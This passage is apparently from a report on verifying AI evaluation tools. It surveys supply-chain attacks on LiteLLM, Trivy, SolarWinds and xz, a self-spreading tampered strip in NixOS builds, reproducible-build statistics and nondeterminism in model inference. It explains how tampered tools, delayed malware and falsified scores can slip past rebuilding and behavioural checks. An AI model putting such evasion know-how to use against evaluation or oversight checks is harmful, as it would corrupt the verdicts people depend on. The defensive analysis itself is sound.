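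The October package stayed on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* reports that several security firms detected it within six minutes of publication, so it remained available for more than an hour and a half after they found it. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* cites the security firm Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads.

### SolarWinds and xz

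The 2020 attack on SolarWinds was harder for customers to detect. An implant waited until the company's build machine started to compile Orion, a program for managing networks, then swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor and put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The security company FireEye found the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a break-in on its own network. The only way to get a different file was to compile the source on a separate, clean machine, which customers couldn't do because Orion's source isn't public.

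The attack on xz exploited a difference between the project's repository and its release archive, the package of source files that Linux distributions commonly build from. xz is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust, then released two versions with a backdoor in early 2024. The malicious code was in both the repository and the archive, disguised as test files, but a build script that activated it was only in the archive.

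Rebuilding from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor bit for bit, and the match would have been falsely reassuring. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the altered script, but archives of this kind normally include some automatically generated files that the repository lacks, so differences were common. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 because remote logins on his test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should.

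The table applies the same comparisons to each attack. The entries are inferences from how the attacks worked, because nobody ran these comparisons in time.

| Attack | Users compare their copies of the new release | Users compare ordinary output | Published file against the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Match | Normal | Only SolarWinds could rebuild it; a clean rebuild would differ |
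| xz, 2024 | Match | Normal, but logins slower | Archive differs from repository, as honest archives often do |
| trivy-action, March 2026 | Match | Normal | Script differs from the main branch |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Match | Normal until a crash | Differs |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Match | Normal | Differs |

Comparing users' copies of the new release would not have exposed any of the five attacks, because every user got the same file from the same place. A useful check compares the release with something the attackers hadn't changed, such as the repository, an older copy or a fresh build. This fits the simple common-source model, in which comparing more copies soon stops helping.

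### Checking behaviour before running a package

CrowdStrike caught the Trivy script after it had started running on customers' machines. *Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to catch malicious code earlier, by running a new version of a package in a sealed environment and comparing its behaviour with an older version's.

Preflight reads the code of the program that will use the package and lists the functions the program imports from each package. A language model then writes a short test that calls those functions, and a conventional program checks that the test calls them all. Preflight installs the package, runs the test and records what the package does, including the network connections it makes, the processes it starts, the files it writes, and any environment variables it reads that may contain secrets.

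If F(P, A) is the set of behaviours that Preflight observes when it exercises package P in the way that program A uses it, the finding for a new version v and an older version b is

F(Pᵥ, A) \ F(P_b, A),

meaning everything the new version did that the old one did not. Two or more critical findings make the verdict "malicious", one makes it "suspicious" and none makes it "clean". Preflight then signs a certificate that is valid only for this program and this list of exact dependency versions, so a change to either requires a new check.

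Jandali and colleagues tested it on malicious releases from four real attacks. One was LiteLLM 1.82.7, which they tested with two different programs.

| Package and use | Older version for comparison | Critical findings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7, as a client | 1.82.6 | 0 | Clean |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7, as a proxy server | 1.82.6 | 14 | Malicious |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41, image recognition | 8.3.40 | 6 | Malicious |
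| ctx 0.2.2, a small utility | 0.1.2 | 3 | Malicious |
| DurableTask, for long-running workflows | None | 3 | Malicious |

The clean verdict is correct for the client program, which only sent requests to models and never loaded the proxy module containing the malicious code, so it would not have triggered the theft. According to the OSV advisory, the code runs when a program loads any part of LiteLLM, but the client test suggests that this isn't true of 1.82.7. An operator who took "clean" to describe the whole package would still be badly wrong. The verdict would probably not hold for 1.82.8, which Jandali and colleagues did not test, because that version ran its malicious code every time Python started.

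The LiteLLM result also needs care because the malicious verdict came from an exploratory test. Before the experiment, the researchers had specified only the client program and the behaviours they expected to find, and that planned test gave a clean verdict. The proxy program, which they added separately, gave the malicious verdict, but it targeted the part of the package known to be bad, and in real use nobody would know which part to target.

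The DurableTask verdict is the weakest. Preflight had no suitable older version to compare against, so it counted every connection as new. Two of the three critical findings were connections to Preflight's own test environment. Without them, only one critical finding would have remained and the verdict would have been "suspicious".

Testing the functions that a program uses made a difference. For Ultralytics and ctx, the researchers also ran a simpler test that loaded the package without calling any of its functions, and it returned "clean" for both malicious releases.

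Preflight also returned "clean" for all 100 harmless packages in the study, most of them related to AI or data analysis. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 3%, a sample of 100 would produce no false alarms about one time in twenty. At a 3% rate, checking the 41 packages that the evaluation program Inspect lists as dependencies would produce at least one false alarm about 70% of the time, assuming the alarms are independent. The true rate may be much lower, but the sample is too small to show it.

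Behavioural checks can also miss code that delays its malicious activity. The malicious Trivy release installed a small downloader that first slept for five minutes, which CrowdStrike thinks was meant to outlast automated analysis. A replacement like the version of Gauge that falsified only Heron's scores would be even harder to catch.

### False verdicts about AI systems

None of the reports on these attacks describes a replaced tool changing a verdict about an AI system, but some of the attacks reached companies that make verification tools. Comet, which sells software for tracking and evaluating AI models, examined the logs of more than 50 code repositories after the March attack and found two automated workflows that had installed a malicious version of LiteLLM. Comet says the exposed secrets were only test credentials. An intruder with credentials that gave more access could have tried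 to publish a compromised version of Comet's evaluation software, much as the attackers did with LiteLLM.

Kiran Raj of Endor Labs, quoted by ITPro, thinks the attackers deliberately chose security tools because these run close to valuable credentials. Their choice had little to do with false verdicts. Besides Trivy, they compromised Checkmarx's scanner KICS. Within about four and a half hours of the October attack, somebody began testing the stolen cloud credentials, partly to see which AI models they gave access to, according to Help Net Security. Wiz links this to a type of fraud in which criminals run AI models at the victim's expense.

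The Trivy attackers stole credentials, but they also controlled the script that ran the scan, so they could have falsified its results. A few extra lines could have removed one vulnerability from every report. This would have needed no credentials, outside server or new process, so the alerts that led CrowdStrike to trivy-action would probably not have gone off. Comparing the scanner's output with that of a clean copy would expose the change if both scanned a program with that vulnerability, but would not have exposed the credential theft. Comparing the script with its clean source would expose both attacks.

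### Attacks that nobody reported

Incident reports cover only attacks that someone discovered. Freund found the xz backdoor because he happened to be measuring login times, and McMahon found the LiteLLM malware because it crashed his editor. Most of these attacks also had to send data out or accept commands, which defenders can notice, but a tool that only alters a score doesn't need to do either. The lack of reported false verdicts is therefore weak evidence that none have occurred, and it can't be used to estimate the probability that a shared source is compromised.

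The companies that write these reports are often the victims or sell the remedy, and their first accounts can be wrong. After the October attack on LiteLLM, Help Net Security reported that the company initially believed the attackers had taken access tokens from the logs of an internal system, probably through a recently patched vulnerability. A day later LiteLLM published an analysis that gave a different cause. According to The Vanguard USA's summary, staff had accidentally put a master key in a public repository in May, noticed the mistake and never revoked the key. LiteLLM has left its early statements online with a warning that parts of them are inaccurate.

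Aqua's account also developed slowly, and Robert complains in *Trivy Act IV Aqua Security Response* that the useful detail arrived thirteen days after the attack. Counts of the malicious trivy-action tags vary. Aqua's post gives both 75 and 76, and BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* gives 75 of 76. CrowdStrike's figure of 76 of 77 is the most reliable, because its engineers downloaded and checked every tag.

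Scan results can conflict even after a package's maker has confirmed an attack. In GCVE's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), a public vulnerability record, one contributor treats every machine that installed LiteLLM 1.107.0 as compromised. The same record includes a report from Amazon's scanner, Inspector, filed eight days after the attack, that found no malicious code in that version. Amazon may have examined a different file, but the record gives no hash to check this.

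## A controlled experiment: one tampered build tool that rebuilding does not reveal

A clean rebuild of Orion would have exposed the SolarWinds attack, and a comparison with the official source would have exposed both attacks on LiteLLM. Both checks assume that nobody has tampered with the build tools. Malka and colleagues tested what happens when someone has. They altered one copy of strip, a utility that trims finished programs, and put it among the programs from which the Linux distribution NixOS builds itself. They then built the system from unmodified source. Of the 3,791 programs they could run from the command line, 3,790 came out altered.

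### How NixOS builds itself

NixOS takes its software from Nixpkgs, a collection of recipes that each give a program's source and the exact steps for building it. The package manager Nix runs those steps in a sandbox that keeps out any tool the recipe doesn't list, so a build can't use whatever compiler happens to be on the machine. Nix still needs a first compiler, so NixOS starts from a bootstrap seed, a small set of ready-made programs from which a distribution builds all its others. In the version that Malka and colleagues used, the seed held about twenty programs, including a C compiler, the C library, a shell and strip.

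NixOS then rebuilds its compiler and basic tools from source in several stages, each using tools from earlier stages. The developers wanted the result to be independent of the seed. According to comments in the bootstrap code, the goal is that the final build environment must not refer to the seed's files, contain any of them, or contain anything that the seed's compiler, assembler or linker generated directly. These rules don't cover a seed program that edits other programs after they are compiled.

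The strip tool removes symbols and other information that a finished program doesn't need in order to run. By default, every package build in NixOS ends by running strip over the new programs, so strip rewrites most of what the distribution ships.

### How the alteration spread

The researchers added a small piece of code to the seed's strip. Whenever a program containing this code starts, the code runs first and then starts the original program, which works as usual. When that program is strip, the code also copies itself into the programs that strip is about to process.

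At some point NixOS builds a new strip from clean source. The compiler produces a clean program, but the build then runs the old strip on it, as it does for any package. The old strip inserts the added code into the new one, which does the same to its own successor. The strip in the final environment, which processes every ordinary package, is therefore altered even though no source file or recipe contains the added code.

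Unlike Thompson's compiler backdoor, the altered strip never reads source code, so rewriting the source can't stop the tampering from carrying over to later builds. It can also affect a wider range of programs, because strip processes finished programs written in any language, while a compiler affects only programs in the languages it compiles. The altered programs included ones from the C, Python, Rust, Go and Lua communities.

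One of them was the Python 3.13 interpreter. An attacker who controlled the interpreter under Inspect could change a model's score without touching Inspect itself. Malka and colleagues didn't try this, but the added code can do anything the user who starts the program can do.

An attacker who wants to use another build tool in this way needs one that is already in the seed, that modifies new copies of itself during the build, and whose new copies go on to do the same job. The researchers examined nearly forty build utilities and found that, besides strip, only patchelf clearly met these conditions. Patchelf adjusts the library locations recorded in finished programs. They thought install and cp, which copy new programs into place, were plausible candidates. Tools such as make, sed and tar don't normally rewrite finished programs. The search left out commands that packages call through their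 own build files, so there may be other candidates.

### What the build and the tests showed

The researchers used the altered seed to build the NixOS graphical installer, which contains 1,199 packages and 6.16 gigabytes of files. Every build succeeded. The installer includes 3,799 programs that a user can start, of which 3,791 run from the command line.

The added code made altered programs easy to count by printing "You've been pwned!" each time one started. It didn't print this during builds, so that the extra line wouldn't make a package fail its own tests. When the researchers ran the 3,791 programs, all of them printed the message except Firefox, whose build recipe skips the strip step.

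They also ran NixOS's functional tests for this installer, which start a complete virtual machine, operate graphical applications and install NixOS from scratch. None failed, because the tests check that the software does what it should, and the genuine programs still worked correctly.

### Why rebuilding and a second compiler find nothing

Suppose ten rebuilders check the official NixOS packages. Each follows the same recipes from the same seed, and the altered strip inserts identical code every time. If the packages are otherwise reproducible, all ten get files that match the official ones bit for bit. Checking the seed's hash doesn't help, because in this attack the altered seed is the official one. In the common-source model, the seed is part of c, the risk that extra copies don't reduce.

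Diverse double-compiling can fail for a similar reason. It replaces the compiler with an unrelated one, but the person doing the check may still use the distribution's strip on both sides of the comparison. The unrelated compiler produces a clean program, the altered strip adds its code, and the result matches the official compiler, which went through the same step. Wheeler's proof still holds, but it assumes that nothing else in the checker's environment affects the result, and the altered strip does.

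Malka and colleagues argue both points from the design of the attack and don't report running rebuilders or diverse double-compiling against it. Their argument is convincing for a checker who uses the distribution's own tools throughout, but someone who ran the same check on a machine with an untampered `strip` should see a mismatch.

### What the Firefox exception suggests

Firefox stayed clean because its build never passed through the altered tool. Rebuilding either Firefox or the shell from the same seed would give a match, even though only Firefox is clean. A rebuilder can get a different result only by avoiding the shared component.

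A checker could test for a tampered strip by running the untrimmed program through another copy of strip, with the same version and settings, built with another distribution's tools. As in diverse double-compiling, two untampered copies should produce the same output. This works only if the other distribution's tools don't descend from the same seed, and Malka and colleagues didn't test a check of this kind. Skipping the strip step isn't a sufficient test, because an untrimmed file differs from a trimmed one anyway.

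In the researchers' experiment, comparing almost any program would have been enough to reveal the tampering, but a careful attacker would alter far fewer programs. They point out that the code could pass unnoticed from one copy of strip to the next, perhaps for years, until the build reached the intended target. If only strip and one other program out of 3,791 carried the code, an independent comparison of 100 programs chosen at random would have about a 5% chance of including either one. Starting with strip, patchelf and the compiler would be far better.

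### How far the result reaches

The experiment covered one revision of one distribution, on one type of processor. Other distributions build themselves differently and may not run strip by default. The prototype can't alter shared libraries (files of code that many programs load) or some less common kinds of program, though the researchers consider these limits of the prototype, not of the method.

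They deliberately made the alteration easy to spot. In addition to the printed message, they put the added code in a part of the file labelled as a payload. Their result therefore shows that the code can spread without breaking anything, but not how long a hidden version would go undetected. Security researchers who examined the files might still find one.

The experiment also starts with the seed already altered. In practice, an attacker would have to compromise the machine that makes or publishes the seed, push through an authorised update, or persuade the maintainers to accept a new one. NixOS contributors discussed this risk in a forum thread called *Bootstrap-files updates amplify exploit of any package into exploit of every package*. They considered a technical fix and rules such as requiring three members of a particular team to approve any change to the seed. Nobody has published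 an estimate of how likely such an attack is, but the xz attack suggests that some attackers are patient enough to try.

### Shrinking the seed until people can read it

Nobody can read twenty compiled programs, so one remedy is to start from something much smaller. The Bootstrappable Builds project, which began in 2016, tries to remove precompiled programs from the build wherever possible. Its greatest success is GNU Guix, another Linux distribution, which now builds more than 22,000 packages from a seed program of 357 bytes (Janneke, 2023, *The Full-Source Bootstrap*).

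The seed program, hex0, turns each pair of hexadecimal digits, such as "58", into the byte with that value and ignores comments. Its own source is a short list of these pairs with a comment explaining each instruction, so a patient reader can compare the program with its source byte by byte. For this reason, the Guix manual counts the 357 bytes as source. hex0 builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, and so on up to a simple C compiler. That compiler builds Mes, a small interpreter with its own C compiler, which is used to build TinyCC and then old versions of GCC.

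The seed has no ready-made strip, so the attack as Malka and colleagues built it would have no starting point. But in 2023 Guix still relied on an existing Linux kernel and a ready-made 25-megabyte copy of the interpreter Guile to run the first builds. Guile runs the build commands, so in principle a tampered copy could interfere with the programs they produce. Somebody also has to read all the source above the seed.

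Jansen (2025), in *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, did something similar for the distribution used in the strip experiment, building a working installation from a tiny seed. Three runs in a virtual machine with 12 logical processor cores took between 17 hours 3 minutes and 17 hours 43 minutes. Early attempts needed manual help because some old source files were hard to download, so Jansen collected them all in advance. The finished system still depended on a prebuilt Rust compiler.

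Nixpkgs developers have since merged a bootstrap that starts from hex0, subject to the usual staging period before release, according to a reply in *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, the forum thread about the thesis. In the developers' chat, *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (2026), one of them listed what people must still trust after that change: the hardware and its firmware, a running Linux kernel, a program that does the work of Nix, and the tiny seed. The revision in the strip experiment still started from the older set of ready-made programs. Once the new bootstrap reaches users, that attack should stop working on ordinary PCs, but support for other processors is still experimental.

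Nixpkgs still uses prebuilt binaries to start building the Rust and Go compilers, which are written in their own languages. An independent Rust compiler called mrustc can build an old official release, which can build the next, and so on. In January 2026 the newest release mrustc could build was 1.74, about twenty behind the current one. *Debootstrapping without Archeology* (Courant, Lepiller and Scherer, 2022) reports a build time of about three hours per release on a good machine, so the chain would take roughly two and a half days, and longer with every new release. The Nixpkgs developers gave this growth as their reason for not using the chain.

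Courant and colleagues took a different route for OCaml, the language in which the proof checker Rocq is written. Rather than revive old versions, they wrote a deliberately simple implementation, Camlboot, which needs only to be good enough to run the official compiler once. It has two parts:

- an interpreter for nearly all of OCaml, about 3,000 lines long and written in a small subset of the language;
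- a compiler for that subset, about 3,300 lines long and written in Scheme, a much simpler language.

Together they run the official compiler's source, which compiles itself. The chain is slow because one simple program interprets another. The first version took more than 30 hours. After the researchers used the interpreter to build a faster copy of itself and ran several jobs at once, the time fell to 3 hours 59 minutes, compared with 1 minute 42 seconds for a normal build. The programming took about two months of one person's time.

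They then used Camlboot as the unrelated compiler in diverse double-compiling, and the result matched the ready-made compiler that came with OCaml 4.07. This is good evidence that nobody had hidden a self-copying backdoor in that compiler. But Camlboot starts from ready-made copies of GCC and Guile, so tampering in GCC that affected both builds equally would not show. The result also applies only to version 4.07. Later versions need a tool written in OCaml, which makes the chain harder to build.

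### Proving which compiler made a file

Zero-knowledge compilation aims to replace rebuilding with a mathematical proof. In *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, Ron and Monperrus (2026) run a compiler inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a program that records a computation step by step and produces a proof that it took place as claimed. The procedure has three stages:

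1. The party that builds the software and the party that checks it agree on a compiler, which they identify by its hash.
2. The builder compiles the source inside the virtual machine and publishes the output with the proof.
3. The checker verifies that the proof matches the source, the agreed compiler and the output.

The checker doesn't have to repeat the build, or trust a chip maker as attested builds require. Ron and Monperrus tested the method with ChibiCC, a small teaching compiler, on 200 randomly generated C files and 52 files from the cryptographic libraries OpenSSL and libsodium. All 252 compiled and passed verification. In tests on the library files, the checker rejected every attempt to substitute the compiler, change the source or the output, or reuse an old proof.

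The first stage is the weak point because the two parties can agree on a dishonest compiler as easily as on an honest one, and the proof will then be valid for a program with a backdoor. The proof in this prototype also ends at assembly code, so it doesn't cover the assembler, the linker or strip. Running strip inside the virtual machine too would prove only that the agreed copy of strip had processed the file, and the proof would still pass if that copy came from the altered seed.

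| Method | Ordinary build | With the method | Still taken on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camlboot, for OCaml 4.07 | 1 min 42 s | 3 h 59 min | Ready-made GCC and Guile |
| Source bootstrap of NixOS | Not reported | 17 h 3 min to 17 h 43 min | Hardware, ready-made Rust compiler |
| Zero-knowledge compilation, median of 200 small C files | 0.009 s | 79 s, plus 50 s for each check | The agreed compiler, the virtual machine |

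For files this small, checking the proof takes more than 5,000 times as long as recompiling the file, and recompiling with the agreed compiler gives much the same assurance. Proofs would be more useful where the checker can't recreate the build environment, or for large programs, because checking time hardly grows with file size.

In principle, somebody could combine the two remedies by running a full-source bootstrap once inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine. Everyone else could then check the proof instead of spending 17 hours on their own build. This is too slow to be practical for now. Ron and Monperrus measured a slowdown of about 8,600 times for a typical small file, and at that rate Jansen's 17-hour build would take nearly 17 years.

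## Measurements of independent rebuilding in software distributions

Building a working system from a human-readable seed takes most of a day. Rebuilding one package with a distribution's usual tools is far easier, and volunteers and researchers have done it for tens of thousands of packages. Their records show how often a rebuild matches the published file when nobody has tampered with either. A mismatch is a useful warning only if untampered files rarely cause one.

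### What a rebuilder does

Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, describe the procedure for Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions. When Debian's servers build a package, they also write a .buildinfo file. This lists the exact source version, the version of every tool and library present during the build, and the hashes of the finished files. To check the package, a rebuilder has to:

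1. download the source and the .buildinfo file;
2. set up a clean system with the listed versions of the compiler and other tools;
3. run the build;
4. compare the hash of the result with the hash of the published file.

The second step needs an archive of old packages, because a distribution's current compiler is usually newer than the one on the list. Debian's archive goes back to 2005. If the hashes differ, the rebuilder can run diffoscope, a program that unpacks both files and shows the differences in readable form. A person then has to decide whether the differences are harmless.

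### Why honest builds differ

Timestamps are the most common cause of mismatched rebuilds. Many build tools write the current date into the program or its manual, so a rebuild on another day produces a different file. Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2025), in *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*, counted 422 known problems that Debian developers had documented and classified by November 2023. Timestamps accounted for 30%, randomness for 17% and the name of the build directory for 16%.

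File order is harder to notice. An operating system may list the files in a directory in any order, so a build that joins files in the order listed can produce different programs on two machines. The output can also differ when a build runs several jobs at once and stores the results in the order they finish.

Developers can fix most of these problems by sorting the lists and giving the tools a fixed date to write, normally that of the last change to the source. A change of environment is harder to deal with. A newer compiler produces different machine code, so a rebuilder who doesn't know which version the publisher used may get a mismatch even though nobody has done anything wrong.

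Méndez Veiga and Hänggi (2025) conclude in *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* that nobody is justified in trusting software that doesn't build reproducibly, because a mismatch could be either harmless or malicious. Most users could not meet that standard. The file is probably fine if diffoscope shows that only a date differs, but someone has to check the differences.

### Match rates in four distributions

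Drexel and colleagues set up their own rebuilder for Arch Linux, and two other research teams have rebuilt old packages in bulk. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025) covers NixOS, and *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (Nanni, Malka and colleagues, 2026) covers F-Droid, an app store for open-source Android apps. Debian's figures come from *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026).

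| Distribution | What the rebuilders tested | Identical | Who compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian, May 2026 | Packages for ordinary PCs in the next release | 97.2% | Debian volunteers |
| NixOS, 2017–2023 | 709,816 builds from 17 dates | 69% to 91%, apart from a dip in 2020 | Researchers, once |
| F-Droid, 2018–2026 | 18,904 app versions that had matched before | About 79% | Researchers, once |
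| Arch Linux, November 2023 | Official packages | 75.8% | Reproducible Builds project |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. F-Droid's sample includes only past successes, and the others do not.

Debian has the best record and the strictest rule. Gevers (2026), of Debian's release team, announced in May that the next release no longer accepts new packages that can't be reproduced, or updates that make an existing package unreproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions. Debian also runs a stress test that builds each package twice under different conditions, for example with the clock set 18 months ahead for the second build. According to Reproducible Builds, 95.4% of packages in the same release passed that test. The 97.2% figure matters more to users because it covers the files they install. The equivalent figure for security updates to the current release was only 82.7%, though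 just 15 source packages caused the shortfall.

Five or six installations of the Debian rebuilder exist, and Levsen urged his audience to set up more, asking "do you really want to put all your trust in me". The existing installations all run rebuilderd, which also serves Arch Linux and Fedora. An attacker who compromised rebuilderd could make all of them report a match.

Drexel and colleagues run their rebuilder at a university in Lucerne, outside the Arch Linux project, and after the initial setup it needed only a refurbished PC. The 75.8% match rate is the Reproducible Builds project's count, and they give no overall rate of their own. Their contribution was to investigate mismatches. One affected 16 packages of Certbot, a program that obtains security certificates for websites. Arch's build instructions changed the version number after the build had installed its dependencies. Nobody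 had noticed that the official packages had therefore used a different version of one library from the one the finished instructions required. Another mismatch, in the firmware updater fwupd, came from a timestamp in a compressed file, and the developers accepted a patch.

In the NixOS study, more than 99% of old packages still built, because NixOS records the build environment precisely. The share of rebuilt packages that matched the originals varied much more. Among Python packages it was 28% in December 2017 and 98% in April 2023, but it fell to 6% in June 2020 because an update to pip, Python's package installer, changed how pip compiled files. A Python package that an attacker had tampered with that month would have been one of thousands of mismatches.

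The researchers also searched the differing files for four common causes. They found dates in 14.8% of the files, and the four causes together explained only 19.7%. Most fixes seem to have been accidental. Of 100 they examined, 93 did not mention reproducibility, and 76 were routine updates. Their comparison was a single project, and NixOS regularly monitors only the packages in its installers. However, Reproducible Builds (2026) reports that Malka has since presented Lila, a decentralised monitoring system for the distribution.

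F-Droid's main difficulty is that old app versions become hard to rebuild. Nanni and colleagues recreated the old build machines as closely as they could, but only 15,831 of the 18,904 app versions built. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failures, and missing source code caused another 10%. Of the versions that built, 94% were identical to the published file. Only around half of the apps about five years old could still be tested. An institute rechecking an old evaluation tool could have the same trouble unless someone archives everything needed to build it.

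For some apps, F-Droid compares its own build with the file that the app's developer built and signed, and it refuses to publish the app if they differ. A match is good evidence because two separate parties built the app. F-Droid also runs a verification server that rebuilds apps after publication, but because F-Droid builds the apps too, an attacker who controlled its systems could falsify both the app and the check. Outside parties are supposed to run such servers eventually, but Nanni and colleagues found that none had started.

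### Signatures and public logs

Few users will rebuild anything, so they rely on records that other people publish. The simplest such record is a signature. Kalu and Davis point out that a signature still works when someone carries a file on a disk into a network without internet access, where users can't check with the registry that the file is genuine.

A signature shows whose key or account signed a file, but the file may still be harmful, and an attacker with stolen publishing credentials can often obtain a valid signature. The same is true of signed origin records, which identify the build service that made a file and the source repository it was built from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) reports that PyPI adopted these records in 2024. They make a false origin easier to spot only if somebody reads them.

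A public log lists the hashes of released files. Anyone can read it, and its operator can't remove or change an entry without leaving evidence. An installer can refuse any file whose hash isn't in the log. Suppose an attacker controls the download server for Gauge and sends a malicious copy only to Oslo. Oslo's installer refuses the copy unless the attacker adds its hash to the log, where Gauge's developers can see an entry for a release they never made. The log's operator might show Oslo a different list from everyone else's, so the institutes also need to compare their copies, which they can do by exchanging a short hash of the whole list.

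But the log gives little protection if the attacker sends the same malicious version to everyone through the normal release process. The log then has one entry that looks like any other release, and every user's copy matches it. All five attacks compared earlier were of this kind. Investigators could still use the log afterwards to see which file users received and when.

Logs and rebuilding would work better together, since rebuilders could publish their hashes in the logs for everyone to compare. Lamb and Zacchiroli suggest that users might trust the hash that more than half of the rebuilders report. Levsen still lists logs of this kind as future work for Debian. Méndez Veiga and Hänggi knew of no package manager or app store that used rebuilders' results to warn users or block a file. Debian users can, however, install a program that reports how many of their packages match, and in Levsen's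 example 60 of 2,268 packages did not.

### How far AI tools are covered

Inspect, LiteLLM and many other AI tools reach users through PyPI, where developers upload files they built themselves. PyPI has no complete record of how each file was built. Cannon (2026) notes in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that Python still lacks a defined way to do reproducible builds, though he thinks one could work without any effort from the people who upload packages.

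In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich, White and their colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 10,449 releases of popular packages that contain only Python code, using two automatic tools, Macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild.

| | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that built | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| Rebuilt files identical to PyPI's | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| Equivalent after removing harmless differences, where the source was the same | 60.2% | 78.9% |

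At most about one release in ten both built and matched exactly. With so many harmless mismatches, a strict comparison is almost useless for detecting attacks. Suppose one package in 10,000 is malicious and always causes a mismatch. At Debian's mismatch rate of about 3%, investigators would find roughly 300 harmless mismatches for each malicious one. At PyPI's rate, they would find more than 8,000.

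Accepting equivalent files reduces false alarms, but it matters which differences the checker ignores. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, accept a rebuild if the remaining differences fall within a fixed list of files and fields they consider non-executable. The list includes PyPI's METADATA file and automatically generated version files. But METADATA also names a package's dependencies, and a version file is often Python code that runs when a program loads the package, so an attacker could hide a change in these files if a checker skipped them entirely.

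One study of 34,005 packages from PyPI and three other registries used only information available to an outsider. Under its looser standard, between 53% and 87% of completed rebuilds passed, depending on the registry. The main obstacle was finding the exact version of the source that the developer had used. Only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages had a signed origin record, which names that version but doesn't give full build instructions. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes another approach, VCAligner, which finds the right version by comparing file contents. In a test on 2,984 PyPI packages, the usual method of looking for a matching version label failed for about 15%.

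Both rebuilding studies sampled packages in general, so neither was designed to give a rate for evaluation or inference tools, but there are reasons to expect a low one. LiteLLM is among the failures Dietrich and White describe. OSS Rebuild didn't support the program that had packaged version 1.83.13, and Macaron couldn't obtain a tool that a later test release needed. Dietrich and White also excluded 317 of their 2,447 packages because these contain compiled parts, which neither rebuilding tool can handle. Much of the software that runs AI models contains compiled parts, including code for graphics chips. Inspect depends on numpy, which also has compiled parts, so an exact rebuild of Inspect's own files would leave some of the code it depends on unchecked.

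In 2023, 98% of NixOS's Python packages matched when rebuilt, so Python itself is not the obstacle. NixOS had an easier task because it rebuilt from its own recipes and compared the results with its own earlier builds, while a PyPI rebuilder has to guess how someone else built the package. An institute could get much of the same benefit by building its evaluation tools from a fixed recipe and asking another institute to repeat the build.

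### Faults that every rebuild copies

None of these studies planted a malicious package to see whether a rebuilder would catch it, so a 97% match rate does not measure how often rebuilding detects attacks. In the NixOS study, the researchers took the source and build tools for each package from NixOS's official server. This was a sensible way to test whether the final build step was repeatable, but tampering in those tools, such as the altered seed program, could have affected the official and rebuilt files in the same way, so that they still matched.

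Rebuilders can't detect faults in the source, such as the xz backdoor, for the same reason. Debian developers have since produced debaudit, which Phoronix's *debaudit Announced As Debian Source Package Auditor* describes as a set of checks that Debian's source packages match the original project's files and repository. That comparison would have revealed the altered xz script, but it can't detect an attack that is entirely in the repository. If one of Gauge's own developers wrote Heron's false score into the public source, every rebuilder would get the published file, bit for bit, and Gauge would still report 12.

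## Laboratory tests: re-running AI computations on different machines

A rebuilder can confirm that the published copy of Gauge matches its source, but not that a laboratory ran this copy or that the company hosting Heron ran the model it advertised. To check that, somebody has to repeat the computation on another machine and compare the outputs. This is easy with Gauge, which gives the same score every time, but harder with a language model, because two honest runs often differ. *DiFR* cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab gave one model the same prompt 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different answers, even though it was set to pick the most probable next word at every step, which removes deliberate randomness.

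### Why honest runs differ

Computers store most of the numbers in an AI model in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. A 32-bit number has 24 binary digits of precision, or about seven decimal digits. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart. The order of addition therefore matters:

- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
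- 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

In the second line, the exact value in brackets is −99,999,999. No 32-bit floating-point number has that value, so the computer rounds it to −100,000,000 and the 1 disappears.

A language model adds up thousands of products to compute a single internal value. Graphics chips (GPUs) split such a sum into blocks and add the blocks in parallel, and a different split can give a slightly different total. The model then scores every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can reverse their order. Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer may then be quite different.

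The way the software splits up its sums changes mainly because servers process several users' requests together, in a batch whose size depends on how busy the service is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size determines the split. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Thinking Machines Lab as saying that services running on ordinary processors (CPUs) have the same problem.

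The company wrote replacement code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of this work, reports that one task took 42 seconds with the new code instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the SGLang team later cut the slowdown from about 62% to about 34%. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) tested nine models and found that the repeatability of their outputs varied by a factor of 5.8.

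### Measuring the distance from a reference copy

One way to check a provider is to allow for some rounding noise and measure whether the output differs by more than that noise can explain. This can also help find bugs. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a bug in its own service that nobody had caught for weeks. It stopped the company's models from choosing the most probable tokens and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

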